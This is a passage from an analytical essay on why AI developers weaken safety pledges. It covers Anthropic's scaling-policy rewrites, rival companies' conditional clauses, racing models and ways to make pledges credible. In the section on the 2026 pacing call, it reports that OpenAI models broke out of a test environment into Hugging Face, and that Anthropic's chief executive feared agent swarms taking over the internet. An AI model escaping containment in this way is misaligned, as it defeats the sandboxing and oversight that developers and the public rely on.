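The evidence from wind and solar power therefore applies best to companies that asked for regulation. If such a company cuts long-term safety work soon after a law it supported is delayed, a plausible reason is that it doubts the government will keep its promises. That explanation is less likely for a company that campaigned against the law, since it probably wanted the delay.

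## Distrust and other reasons for dropping a safety pledge

Anthropic has asked for regulation and has explained at length why it withdrew one of its safety promises. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is therefore the clearest case for checking whether distrust had an effect, although a company has obvious reasons to describe its own motives favorably.

### A pledge to pause, and how it changed

In the first version of the policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. The promise applied regardless of what competitors did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

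In October 2024 Anthropic repeated its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but added an exception in a footnote. If another developer passed one of the policy's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because its models would add little to the danger. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act.

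The third version, in February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which everyone gains if all act together but nobody can get the result alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the most careless companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide measures alone.

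The 2024 footnote already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival raced ahead without any, so the distrust of rivals that this seems to express did not require a rewrite. The company also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", though it thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The rewrite therefore released Anthropic from its promise even if no rival misbehaved.

Anthropic gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

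Governments had also disappointed the company. In 2023 it had hoped that by the time models became very dangerous, the world would recognize the danger and governments would help with safeguards that no company could build alone. By 2026 it saw an "anti-regulatory political climate" in Washington. Doubt about others therefore contributed to the decision, but the company doubted governments at least as much as it doubted rivals, and the promise itself was part of the problem.

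### What Anthropic now promises about competitors

An appendix to the policy replaces the old footnote with three conditional commitments. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model could cross it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company would also consider the threshold met if it observed or expected AI progress at twice the earlier rate, where automation was a plausible cause and progress was likely to accelerate further.

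| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, with delays if necessary |
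| A competitor has a much better safeguard | Strong evidence of this, and a cost to Anthropic no higher than the competitor's | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay anything |

The first two commitments don't cover the most dangerous kind of race, in which two developers are level and neither can tell how careful the other is. In that case, Anthropic has no clear lead and no strong evidence about its rival, so it hasn't promised to delay. If its rival adopted the same appendix, both could race without breaking their word, each waiting for strong evidence that the other was being careful.

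The second commitment also stops applying if even one company is careless, so the more competitors Anthropic has, the less likely it is to apply.

Anthropic has to hold back only when the evidence about its rivals is clear or strong, so it may continue when it lacks such evidence. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. The old pledge put the burden on Anthropic, which had to stop unless it had adequate safeguards.

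Some checks limit this freedom. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, must approve the report. The company must also describe what it has done to promote regulation. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations that the three commitments don't cover.

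### Clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

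The last condition keeps developers from using each other's cuts to justify going ever lower. Suppose two developers with the same clause both have safeguards at level 10, and one breaks its promise and drops to 4. The other may then drop only to 5. The first can't cite that drop as a reason to go down to 3, because its own clause requires it to stay above 5. Anthropic's 2024 footnote has no such floor, so each cut could justify another.

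Google DeepMind was vaguer in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that they would protect society only if all relevant organisations adopted similar ones. It added that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. It did not specify any event that would release it from the framework, or any minimum safeguards it would keep regardless of what others did.

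So by early 2025 all three companies had made at least some of their safety promises depend on each other's conduct. A rival could infer from these clauses that the companies expected to face this problem, but not that any had already relaxed a safeguard because of it. Lawyers also like to leave room for unforeseen events, and would probably have asked for such clauses even at a company that trusted its rivals completely.

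### Was the original promise a mistake?

Holden Karnofsky and Sam Bowman, who both work at Anthropic, argue that it was a mistake to make rigid promises while knowing so little about later models. Anthropic's experience supports their argument. When the company wrote the first version of its safety policy, language models were essentially chatbots. A year later, it reported four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of the policy. For example, one set of tests was three days late, partly because staff wanted to improve them. In one area, the company had also promised a safety margin for its tests that nobody yet knew how to measure.

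A bad safety pledge can do more harm than a late safety test. Anthropic could have technically kept its pledge by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it says this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It could also have stopped alone, but this would have had little effect on the total danger if its rivals carried on. If those were the real alternatives, openly replacing the pledge was better than keeping it in name only.

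Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argue that people had relied on the pledge and that breaking such promises makes later coordination harder. Anthropic's chief executive provides some of the best evidence for the first point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he recalls recruiting thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. An employee who turned down another offer because of the pause pledge can't take that decision back.

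Their second point follows from how a broken promise changes trust. In the earlier illustration, one broken promise would lower a company's trust in its rival from 0.75 to 0.60, barely above the 0.58 it needed for holding back to make sense. Anthropic gave public notice instead of secretly breaking its word, so a fair-minded rival might lower its trust by less. But the pledge was meant to bind Anthropic when stopping became expensive, and the company withdrew it as that time seemed to be approaching.

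Both sides can be right, since it may have been unwise to make the promise and still harmful to withdraw it. A narrower promise, or one that specified who could change it and how much notice they had to give, would have answered much of Karnofsky and Bowman's objection with less harm to the people who relied on it.

### Explanations that don't need distrust

A company might benefit from cutting safety whatever its rivals do, as in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, or most of the harm might fall on outsiders. In either case, the company would make the same choice even if its rivals were more reliable.

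Investors may also press for speed. Karpf (2026) grants in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing for an initial public offering (IPO). In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter published five days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was very worried but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Investor pressure can be hard to separate from distrust, since shareholders may demand speed because they don't expect competitors to hold back.

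A company's leaders may think the danger is small, or that they can manage it. Amodei believes that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Someone who believes the risks can be made very small has less reason to stop than someone who thinks nobody knows how to build such systems safely.

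Leaders may also think that staying ahead makes the world safer. Amodei calls his version a "race to the top". When a recruit accepts an offer because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then tend to become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works better for a leading company, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can also set an example from second place, and that if even the best current practice is badly inadequate, competing on safety and capabilities at once is a bad trade.

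Finally, distrust may be an excuse. A company that never intended to slow down can always name a competitor who might not.

### A model in which nobody distrusts anybody

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much racing such motives could produce without any distrust. In its model, three equal AI developers each decide what share of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at one developer ruins all three, but a developer that finishes sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

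Slowing down gives safety research more time. Gan measures the benefit as the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, the total danger added up over the takeoff. A developer accepts the month only if this reduction is at least as large as a hurdle:

hurdle = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry would be worth at the end. Gan uses *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The hurdle is then about 8.3% a month, from three sources:

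- Discounting contributes 0.25%, because each developer wants its reward sooner.
- Shared hazard contributes 0.50%, because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates for the industry.
- The contest contributes 7.5%, because each month gained takes some of the chance of winning away from rivals.

If the three developers had to follow a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, only discounting would remain, and they would accept any month that cut the hazard by at least 0.25%. Removing the motives separately gives these results (the 37 months come from putting the research share into Gan's formula for arrival dates):

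| Motives at work | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, shared hazard and contest | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Discounting and contest | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Discounting and shared hazard | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Discounting only (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing carries 69 percentage points more risk than the common rule. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of those points, or 91% of the gap. Removing it after the shared hazard eliminates only 39%. The order matters because the two motives multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger is three times as easily tempted by the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap.

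These percentages depend heavily on the assumed danger. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from a measurement. When Gan lowers it to 25%, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average (69% if it is counted first, 20% if second), so shared hazard becomes the larger motive.

The 7.5% comes from Gan's assumption that racing developers spend half their computing power on capabilities, not from a measurement of how much anyone wants to win. Gan sets κ so that the model produces this split. Discounting and shared hazard account for only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3% hurdle, and this choice of κ attributes the rest to the contest. No value of κ makes the assumed race stable if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%.

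The developers in this model race even though they know exactly what their rivals will do. They would break a voluntary pledge to follow the common pace, because each would gain by speeding up again. If one developer slowed to that pace alone, its rivals would cut their capability research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. This reduction is only 27% of what the same pace would achieve if it bound every developer.

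Raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the risk only to about 54%, because the developers respond by racing faster. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

Gan's results make it plausible that competition alone could lead developers to abandon a pledge to slow down. They do not show that distrust is unimportant, because each developer in the model picks one research share and keeps it throughout. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can watch each other and change speed, whether both race can depend on what they expect of their rival. Gan also leaves out harm to the public, so "shared hazard" covers only developers' own losses.

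### What each explanation predicts

If distrust is the main cause, a developer should hold back when it has a clear lead, since a rival can't quickly take advantage of its restraint. It should also hold back when it can check that rivals are doing the same, and it should keep funding safety work that pays regardless of what they do. The other explanations predict different combinations:

| Main cause | With a clear lead | When it can check rivals' restraint | Safety work that pays regardless |
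|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Slows down | Slows down | Keeps funding it |
| Cutting safety pays whatever others do | Slows little | Slows only if cheating brings a penalty | Keeps funding it |
| Harm falls on outsiders | Slows little | Slows little | Keeps funding what protects the company |
| Investors want speed | Slows little | Slows if investors accept the evidence | Cuts work that pays late |
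| Leaders think the risk is small | Doesn't slow | Doesn't slow | Spends little on it |
| Leaders think that leading helps safety | Slows only as far as it can stay ahead | Slows only as far as it can stay ahead | Keeps funding it |
| Distrust is an excuse | Finds another reason | Finds another reason | Spends as little as it can |

A company in either of the first two rows would want a law that binds every developer, so its support for one doesn't show which row it belongs in. In an assurance game, the law removes doubt about rivals, and in a prisoner's dilemma, both sides do better if neither can defect. The two cases would differ in how the company behaves when it is confident that its rivals are holding back but would face no penalty for speeding up itself.

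### The call for pacing in September 2026

Events in 2026 provided some evidence on several of these predictions. The first scare came at OpenAI, which revealed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios reported that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

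OpenAI's own models looked more dangerous that week, and nothing suggests that it trusted its rivals more. This fits the explanation that leaders slow down only when they take the risk seriously. But the incident doesn't rule out distrust as an explanation. As in the earlier model of a race to build superintelligence, when danger rises, a developer needs less trust before stopping makes sense, so a frightened developer might pause without trusting its rivals any more than before.

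In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had already made a conditional offer to slow down, and reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. On 12 September Amodei went further and called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, and the Hugging Face break-in suggested what more capable models might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Neither reason was that rivals had become more reliable.

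His rivals responded quickly. Altman agreed and promised outside evaluators the same employee-like access (post quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk wrote, "Dario is right", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established" (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

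Public statements like these should help if every developer wants to slow down and is held back only by doubts about the others. Each company learned that its main rivals at least claimed to want the same thing. Yet the agreement they signed at the White House 17 days later contained no limit on speed. Distrust could explain this, because nobody could check what the others would do. A prisoner's dilemma explains it equally well, since a company loses nothing by endorsing a slower race and may gain if its rivals take the endorsement seriously.

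The call could also be read as self-interested. A company in front benefits if everyone slows down together, because its lead lasts longer. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. The timing also fits the distrust explanation, since holding back is least risky for the company in front. The call doesn't fit the idea that Anthropic's leaders think the risk is trivial, unless Amodei was insincere.

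### What Anthropic did alone

The announcements of 30 November are better evidence because they included specific numbers. Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

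The law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is between a sixth and a quarter of what it wants for everyone. A company that distrusts its competitors but is willing to wait might do this, taking a small risk alone and offering more if others join. But a company that wanted credit for restraint without giving up much speed could choose the same numbers.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, takes the second view. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After reading the new pledge, he thought 85 would have been more accurate. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach the most dangerous level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.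 Anthropic can also keep using its older models for research during each wait.

Amodei calls the 14-day delay a first small step and an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow. If Anthropic extends the delay when rivals adopt similar waits, and keeps it at 14 days when they don't, that would be good evidence of conditional cooperation. If rivals match the delay and Anthropic still doesn't extend it, distrust will look more like an excuse.

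Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. This is evidence against the idea that investors won't tolerate any slowdown, but it is weak evidence. One morning's price doesn't show what shareholders would accept over several years, and they may have been pleased that the delay was so short.

Anthropic also seems to have continued long-range safety work that doesn't depend on rivals. By April 2026 it had launched the "moonshot" security research projects it had promised in February and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. This fits distrust better than general impatience, but it doesn't rule out a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company would also keep safety work that benefits it on balance, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic sets these goals and grades itself on them, and a list of projects doesn't show how much money or computing power they receive.

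No one has yet tested the remaining prediction, about what a developer does when it can check whether its rivals are holding back. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators inside the company. If evaluators at OpenAI could confirm that it was also holding back, and both companies then slowed further without any penalty, distrust would be the best explanation for their earlier speed. If they raced despite that assurance, another explanation would be better.

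### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the company only has to "observe or expect" a doubling.

The statement brought the promises about competitors much closer to taking effect. If Anthropic had or was about to have a highly capable model, it would have to delay if either it was clearly in the lead or all its relevant competitors had strong safety measures. On the public evidence, neither condition for delay was met.

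Karpf thought Anthropic was winning, but the first commitment requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. Amodei had written in September that AI was starting to accelerate its own development across the industry. Anyone who believed this would find it hard to be sure that OpenAI and Google were far behind.

The second commitment requires strong evidence that every relevant competitor can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Pachocki, chief scientist at one of Anthropic's rivals, had written in early September that no developer, including his own company, had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Anthropic can therefore hardly claim strong evidence that its rivals are safe.

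The third commitment could have applied if a competitor had a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy cheaply. Even then, Anthropic would have promised only a significant effort, not a delay.

The six-week delay and the 14-day wait appear to have been voluntary. That is slight evidence against the strictest version of the distrust explanation, in which a developer never holds back until it is sure its rivals will too, and against the idea that racing is always to a developer's advantage. But outsiders can't tell how much of the six weeks was a sacrifice, because training runs slip for many reasons and a company that was going to be late anyway might present the delay as caution.

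The February rewrite may have mattered more than either delay. Since March 2025, Anthropic had treated a dramatic acceleration of AI research as a threshold that required its own safeguards, and it had promised not to train or deploy models without the required safeguards. Less than nine months after withdrawing that promise, Anthropic announced that it had reached a threshold of the kind the promise covered. The wording of the threshold has changed since March 2025, however, and an expectation about future models might not have been enough to trigger the old one.

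## Ways to make a safety promise credible

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because its own board had the power to rewrite the policy, and the only penalty was criticism. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people in that position can make their promises believable. He imagined a kidnapper who wants to release his victim but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim promises to keep quiet, but both know he will have no reason to once he is free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess a shameful secret, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked.

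Companies do something similar when they sign a contract. Schelling pointed out that companies can borrow money and make deals because they can be sued.

A developer that wants rivals to believe its safety promise has to put something at risk, so that it would lose more by breaking the promise than by keeping it. Someone else also has to be able to notice a breach and impose the loss.

### Posting a bond

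The most direct method is a bond. The developer deposits money with an independent custodian and loses the deposit if it breaks the promise. A bond of *B* deters cheating if the expected loss, *qB*, is at least *G*, where *G* is what the developer would gain by cheating and *q* is the probability that inspectors would catch it. The bond therefore has to be at least *G*/*q*. If cheating would gain $2 billion and inspectors would catch it 40% of the time, the bond has to be at least $5 billion. If they would catch it 80% of the time, $2.5 billion is enough.

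Inspectors also make mistakes. If an honest developer has a 5% chance of losing its bond to a false alarm, cheating raises the risk of forfeiture by only 35 percentage points, and the bond has to be about $5.7 billion. The honest developer would then lose $286 million on average, which may be enough to keep it from signing. The forfeited money shouldn't go to rivals, because that would give them a reason to make accusations.

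Tan proposes that AGI developers post a bond, which they would lose if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. A bond that paid out only after a global catastrophe would be useless, since nobody would be left to collect it.

Tan also calculates how large the bond would need to be. In the earlier example, deploying cost 1, the AGI had an even chance of being safe, and a catastrophe cost each side 10. Two rivals rushed to deploy once the prize was worth more than 2, but they would wait until it was worth 22 if they counted both sides' losses. Under Tan's equation, it takes a bond of 20 to make them wait that long. But in the equation, the developer loses the bond only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. If the developer lost it for any uncertified deployment, as Tan proposes in the text, a bond of 10 would be enough.

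Tan acknowledges that no company or government could deposit enough to cover a global catastrophe. A smaller bond would still help, and Tan thinks bonds are best suited to severe but survivable accidents. In Tan's equation, a bond of 4 raises the value at which the rivals deploy from 2 to 6. The method fails when winning is worth so much that a developer would give up the deposit to win.

### Sharing the prize

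Rivals can also make cheating less rewarding by agreeing to share the prize. In the same example, both developers would wait until the value reached 22 if the one that finished second received about 45% of it. The split has to be closer to even when the danger is greater. If each side would lose 100 instead of 10 in a catastrophe, the second-place developer would need 49.5%.

Tan cites the windfall clause as a way to make a safety promise credible. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, such as profits above 1% of the world's economic output. A company might sign because it doesn't expect to earn that much, and the promise costs very little until its profits reach that level.

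But the clause is meant to benefit humanity in general, and Tan's result depends on paying the *rival*. In the earlier example, a 40% share for the rival made developers wait until the prize was worth 10. If the winner gives that 40% to charity instead, developers wait only until the prize is worth about 3.3, because finishing second still pays nothing.

A developer can share in a rival's success without a treaty by owning some of the rival's shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists Google among the partners that hold non-voting Anthropic shares. Google therefore gains something if Anthropic beats it, but these shares give Anthropic no stake in Google's success.

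The main weakness of a promise to share the wealth from AGI is that it would be hard to enforce. A company that had won the race to AGI might be richer than the governments trying to collect from it, and it would have made the promise when it had much less to lose.

### Promises that take effect together

A developer that fears being the only one to hold back can sign an assurance contract, which binds no one until enough developers have signed. The Paris climate agreement, for example, took effect only after at least 55 countries producing at least 55% of the world's emissions had joined.

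In the earlier assurance game, a developer that stayed safe alone earned nothing, so it would stay safe only if it was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would too. With an assurance contract, a developer that signs earns 4 if its rival also signs. If the rival refuses, the developer can still cut safety and earn 2, as it would have without the contract. It should therefore sign even if it thinks the rival is only 10% likely to do so.

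An enforceable contract of this kind would also work in the prisoner's dilemma, because neither side could sign and then defect. Each developer would no longer have to trust its rival to comply voluntarily, but it would still have to trust a court or custodian to make the rival comply.

It is hard to choose how many signatures to require. If five developers are each 90% likely to sign, and their decisions are independent, a contract that needs all five has a 59% chance of taking effect, while one that needs four has a 92% chance. But under the four-signature rule, each company would like to be the one left out. In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested paying those who sign a bonus if too few others join, so that even a company that expects the contract to fail has a reason to sign. Someone, perhaps a foundation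 or a government, would have to fund the bonus.

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains an unusual unilateral promise to cooperate. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. Keeping the promise would end a race at its most dangerous point, but OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and no rival can sue over that decision. A company with investors to satisfy also seems unlikely to conclude that its main competitor deserves its help.

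Competition law limits what developers can promise one another. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. Unlike the carmakers, AI developers would be agreeing to do more for the public, and European law can exempt agreements that benefit consumers. But an agreement to delay better products also restricts technical development, and companies would have to show that the gain in safety justified it.

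The developers could jointly ask for a law that slows all of them, since American courts generally protect joint lobbying. They could also make separate conditional promises, as Anthropic has, although a court might see matching announcements as a hidden agreement.

### Who controls the company

A company can also try to bind its future managers by giving outsiders power over them. Anthropic's main device for this is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. (One seat was vacant in October 2026.)

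Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes how the trust would work after a stock-market listing. The trust elects and removes a majority of the board through a special share. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds another special share, with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Public shareholders split the remaining 49.9%, so they can't force the company to speed up however many shares they buy. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their financial reason to race without reducing their vote.

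The founders can lose their majority in two ways. As Lichtenberg explains, their share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have been in the holding company for 90 days. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the share follows the public shareholders' vote.

The trust's share has no end date, but people have long argued about who could take away its power. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust's rules without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. The blog post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic hadn't shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

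*Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post written shortly before the October filing, found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the consent of both the trust and large majorities of shareholders. But the trust agreement was still secret, and the post presumed that the agreement let some large majority dissolve the trust.

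If the 2023 rule survives the listing and counts the founders' share, the founders could probably decide what happens to the trust. If an amendment needed 75% of the vote, public shareholders could not pass one without the founders, but the founders could pass one with only about half of the public's votes. If the founders' share lapsed, three quarters of the public's votes would be enough.

Even a secure trust decides only who sits on the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic's directors approve changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy and only have to consult the trust. The company is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue it for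 failing to do so. This structure makes it easier to believe that Anthropic will resist impatient investors, but it doesn't protect a rival if the founders and directors themselves decide to race.

Formal power can fail as well. In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. OpenAI's investors had no vote, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Anthropic has planned for a class of stock that gives its employees a vote on certain limited matters, but they may have more influence through their ability to resign.

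### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, makes some voluntary pledges legally binding. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models must follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a company doesn't.

The company may still rewrite the framework without the state's approval, but it has to publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The law specifies the subjects the framework must cover, such as how the company tests for catastrophic risks, but not how strict the framework must be.

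A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces. Anthropic deals with California's SB 53 in a separate compliance framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. This separation is understandable, because a law that fines companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the company published five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

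Vague wording makes enforcement harder. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that it had to apply those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what the company wrote in its framework. The governor's amendments removed that rule.

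These fines are tiny compared with the possible gains from cheating. If the state catches 40% of violations, a $1 million fine deters only violations worth less than $400,000 to the company. The laws probably deter cheating more effectively by producing evidence, since a court ruling that a developer broke its own framework would hurt its reputation with customers, employees and rivals.

The EU's rules are harder for a company to escape by rewriting its own safety framework. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is optional, and Meta refused. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to write a framework, follow it and send updates to the EU's AI Office. They may revise the framework, but the Act still requires them to assess and reduce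 serious risks, so a company that weakened its framework too much could break the law even if it followed the framework.

The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more, and order it to withdraw a model from the European market. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. With a 40% chance of detection, that fine would deter a violation worth up to $600 million, well short of the $2 billion in the earlier example. Losing European customers could cost the company more than the fine. Developers also have to guess whether politicians will weaken these duties, as they do with any government rule.

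### Checking what a rival does

Bonds, contracts and laws depend on someone noticing a breach. A rival can see when a developer releases a model, but needs help to see which models the developer trains or uses internally.

Anthropic has promised to have an outside reviewer examine a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for an outside researcher to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review of a risk report, which may be public or private. The reviewer sees an almost complete version, must have no financial interest in the company, and can publish criticism as long as it doesn't reveal confidential details. Rivals could learn much more from such a review than from the White House Accord's audits, whose findings go to the company's board.

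But the reviewer can't stop a release, and may not publish anything until weeks after Anthropic's board has seen the report. Anthropic also commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its own procedures, but that review doesn't assess whether its decisions were wise.

A developer's use of computing power is easier to check than its judgement, because training a frontier model takes many specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's records of its training runs.

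Inspecting a random sample of chips works well against large violations. If a forbidden training run used 1% of a developer's chips, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one used in that run. They would find nothing if the developer did the training on chips it had not declared, so someone also has to track chips from the factory onwards. More efficient training methods make violations harder to detect, because they reduce the number of chips a developer has to hide.

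### Why a pause between countries may not last

No court can enforce an agreement between countries to pause AI development. If one country cheats, the main penalty is that the other resumes development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long the threat of that penalty can sustain an agreement.

In Gan's example, one country leads another in AI by six months. Both stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. If the follower cheats, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower overtakes it. Catching up takes the follower 12 months rather than six, because 81% of its initial progress comes from picking up the leader's advances, and it has less left to copy as the gap closes.

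Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that cheats can move faster the later it starts. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a secret programme that starts a year into the pause needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Anyone comparing the two countries' best models would see no change.

Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If the other side catches it in time, they race and it gets 1.0. When *c* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay if

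2.5 ≥ 1.0*c* + 3.2(1 − *c*)

This holds when *c* is at least 32%. As the time available for catching a cheat shrinks, the countries have to spend more on monitoring to keep *c* that high. But pausing is worth only 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. With Gan's monitoring costs, they reach that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when catching up takes 6.9 months.

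| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Can't start |
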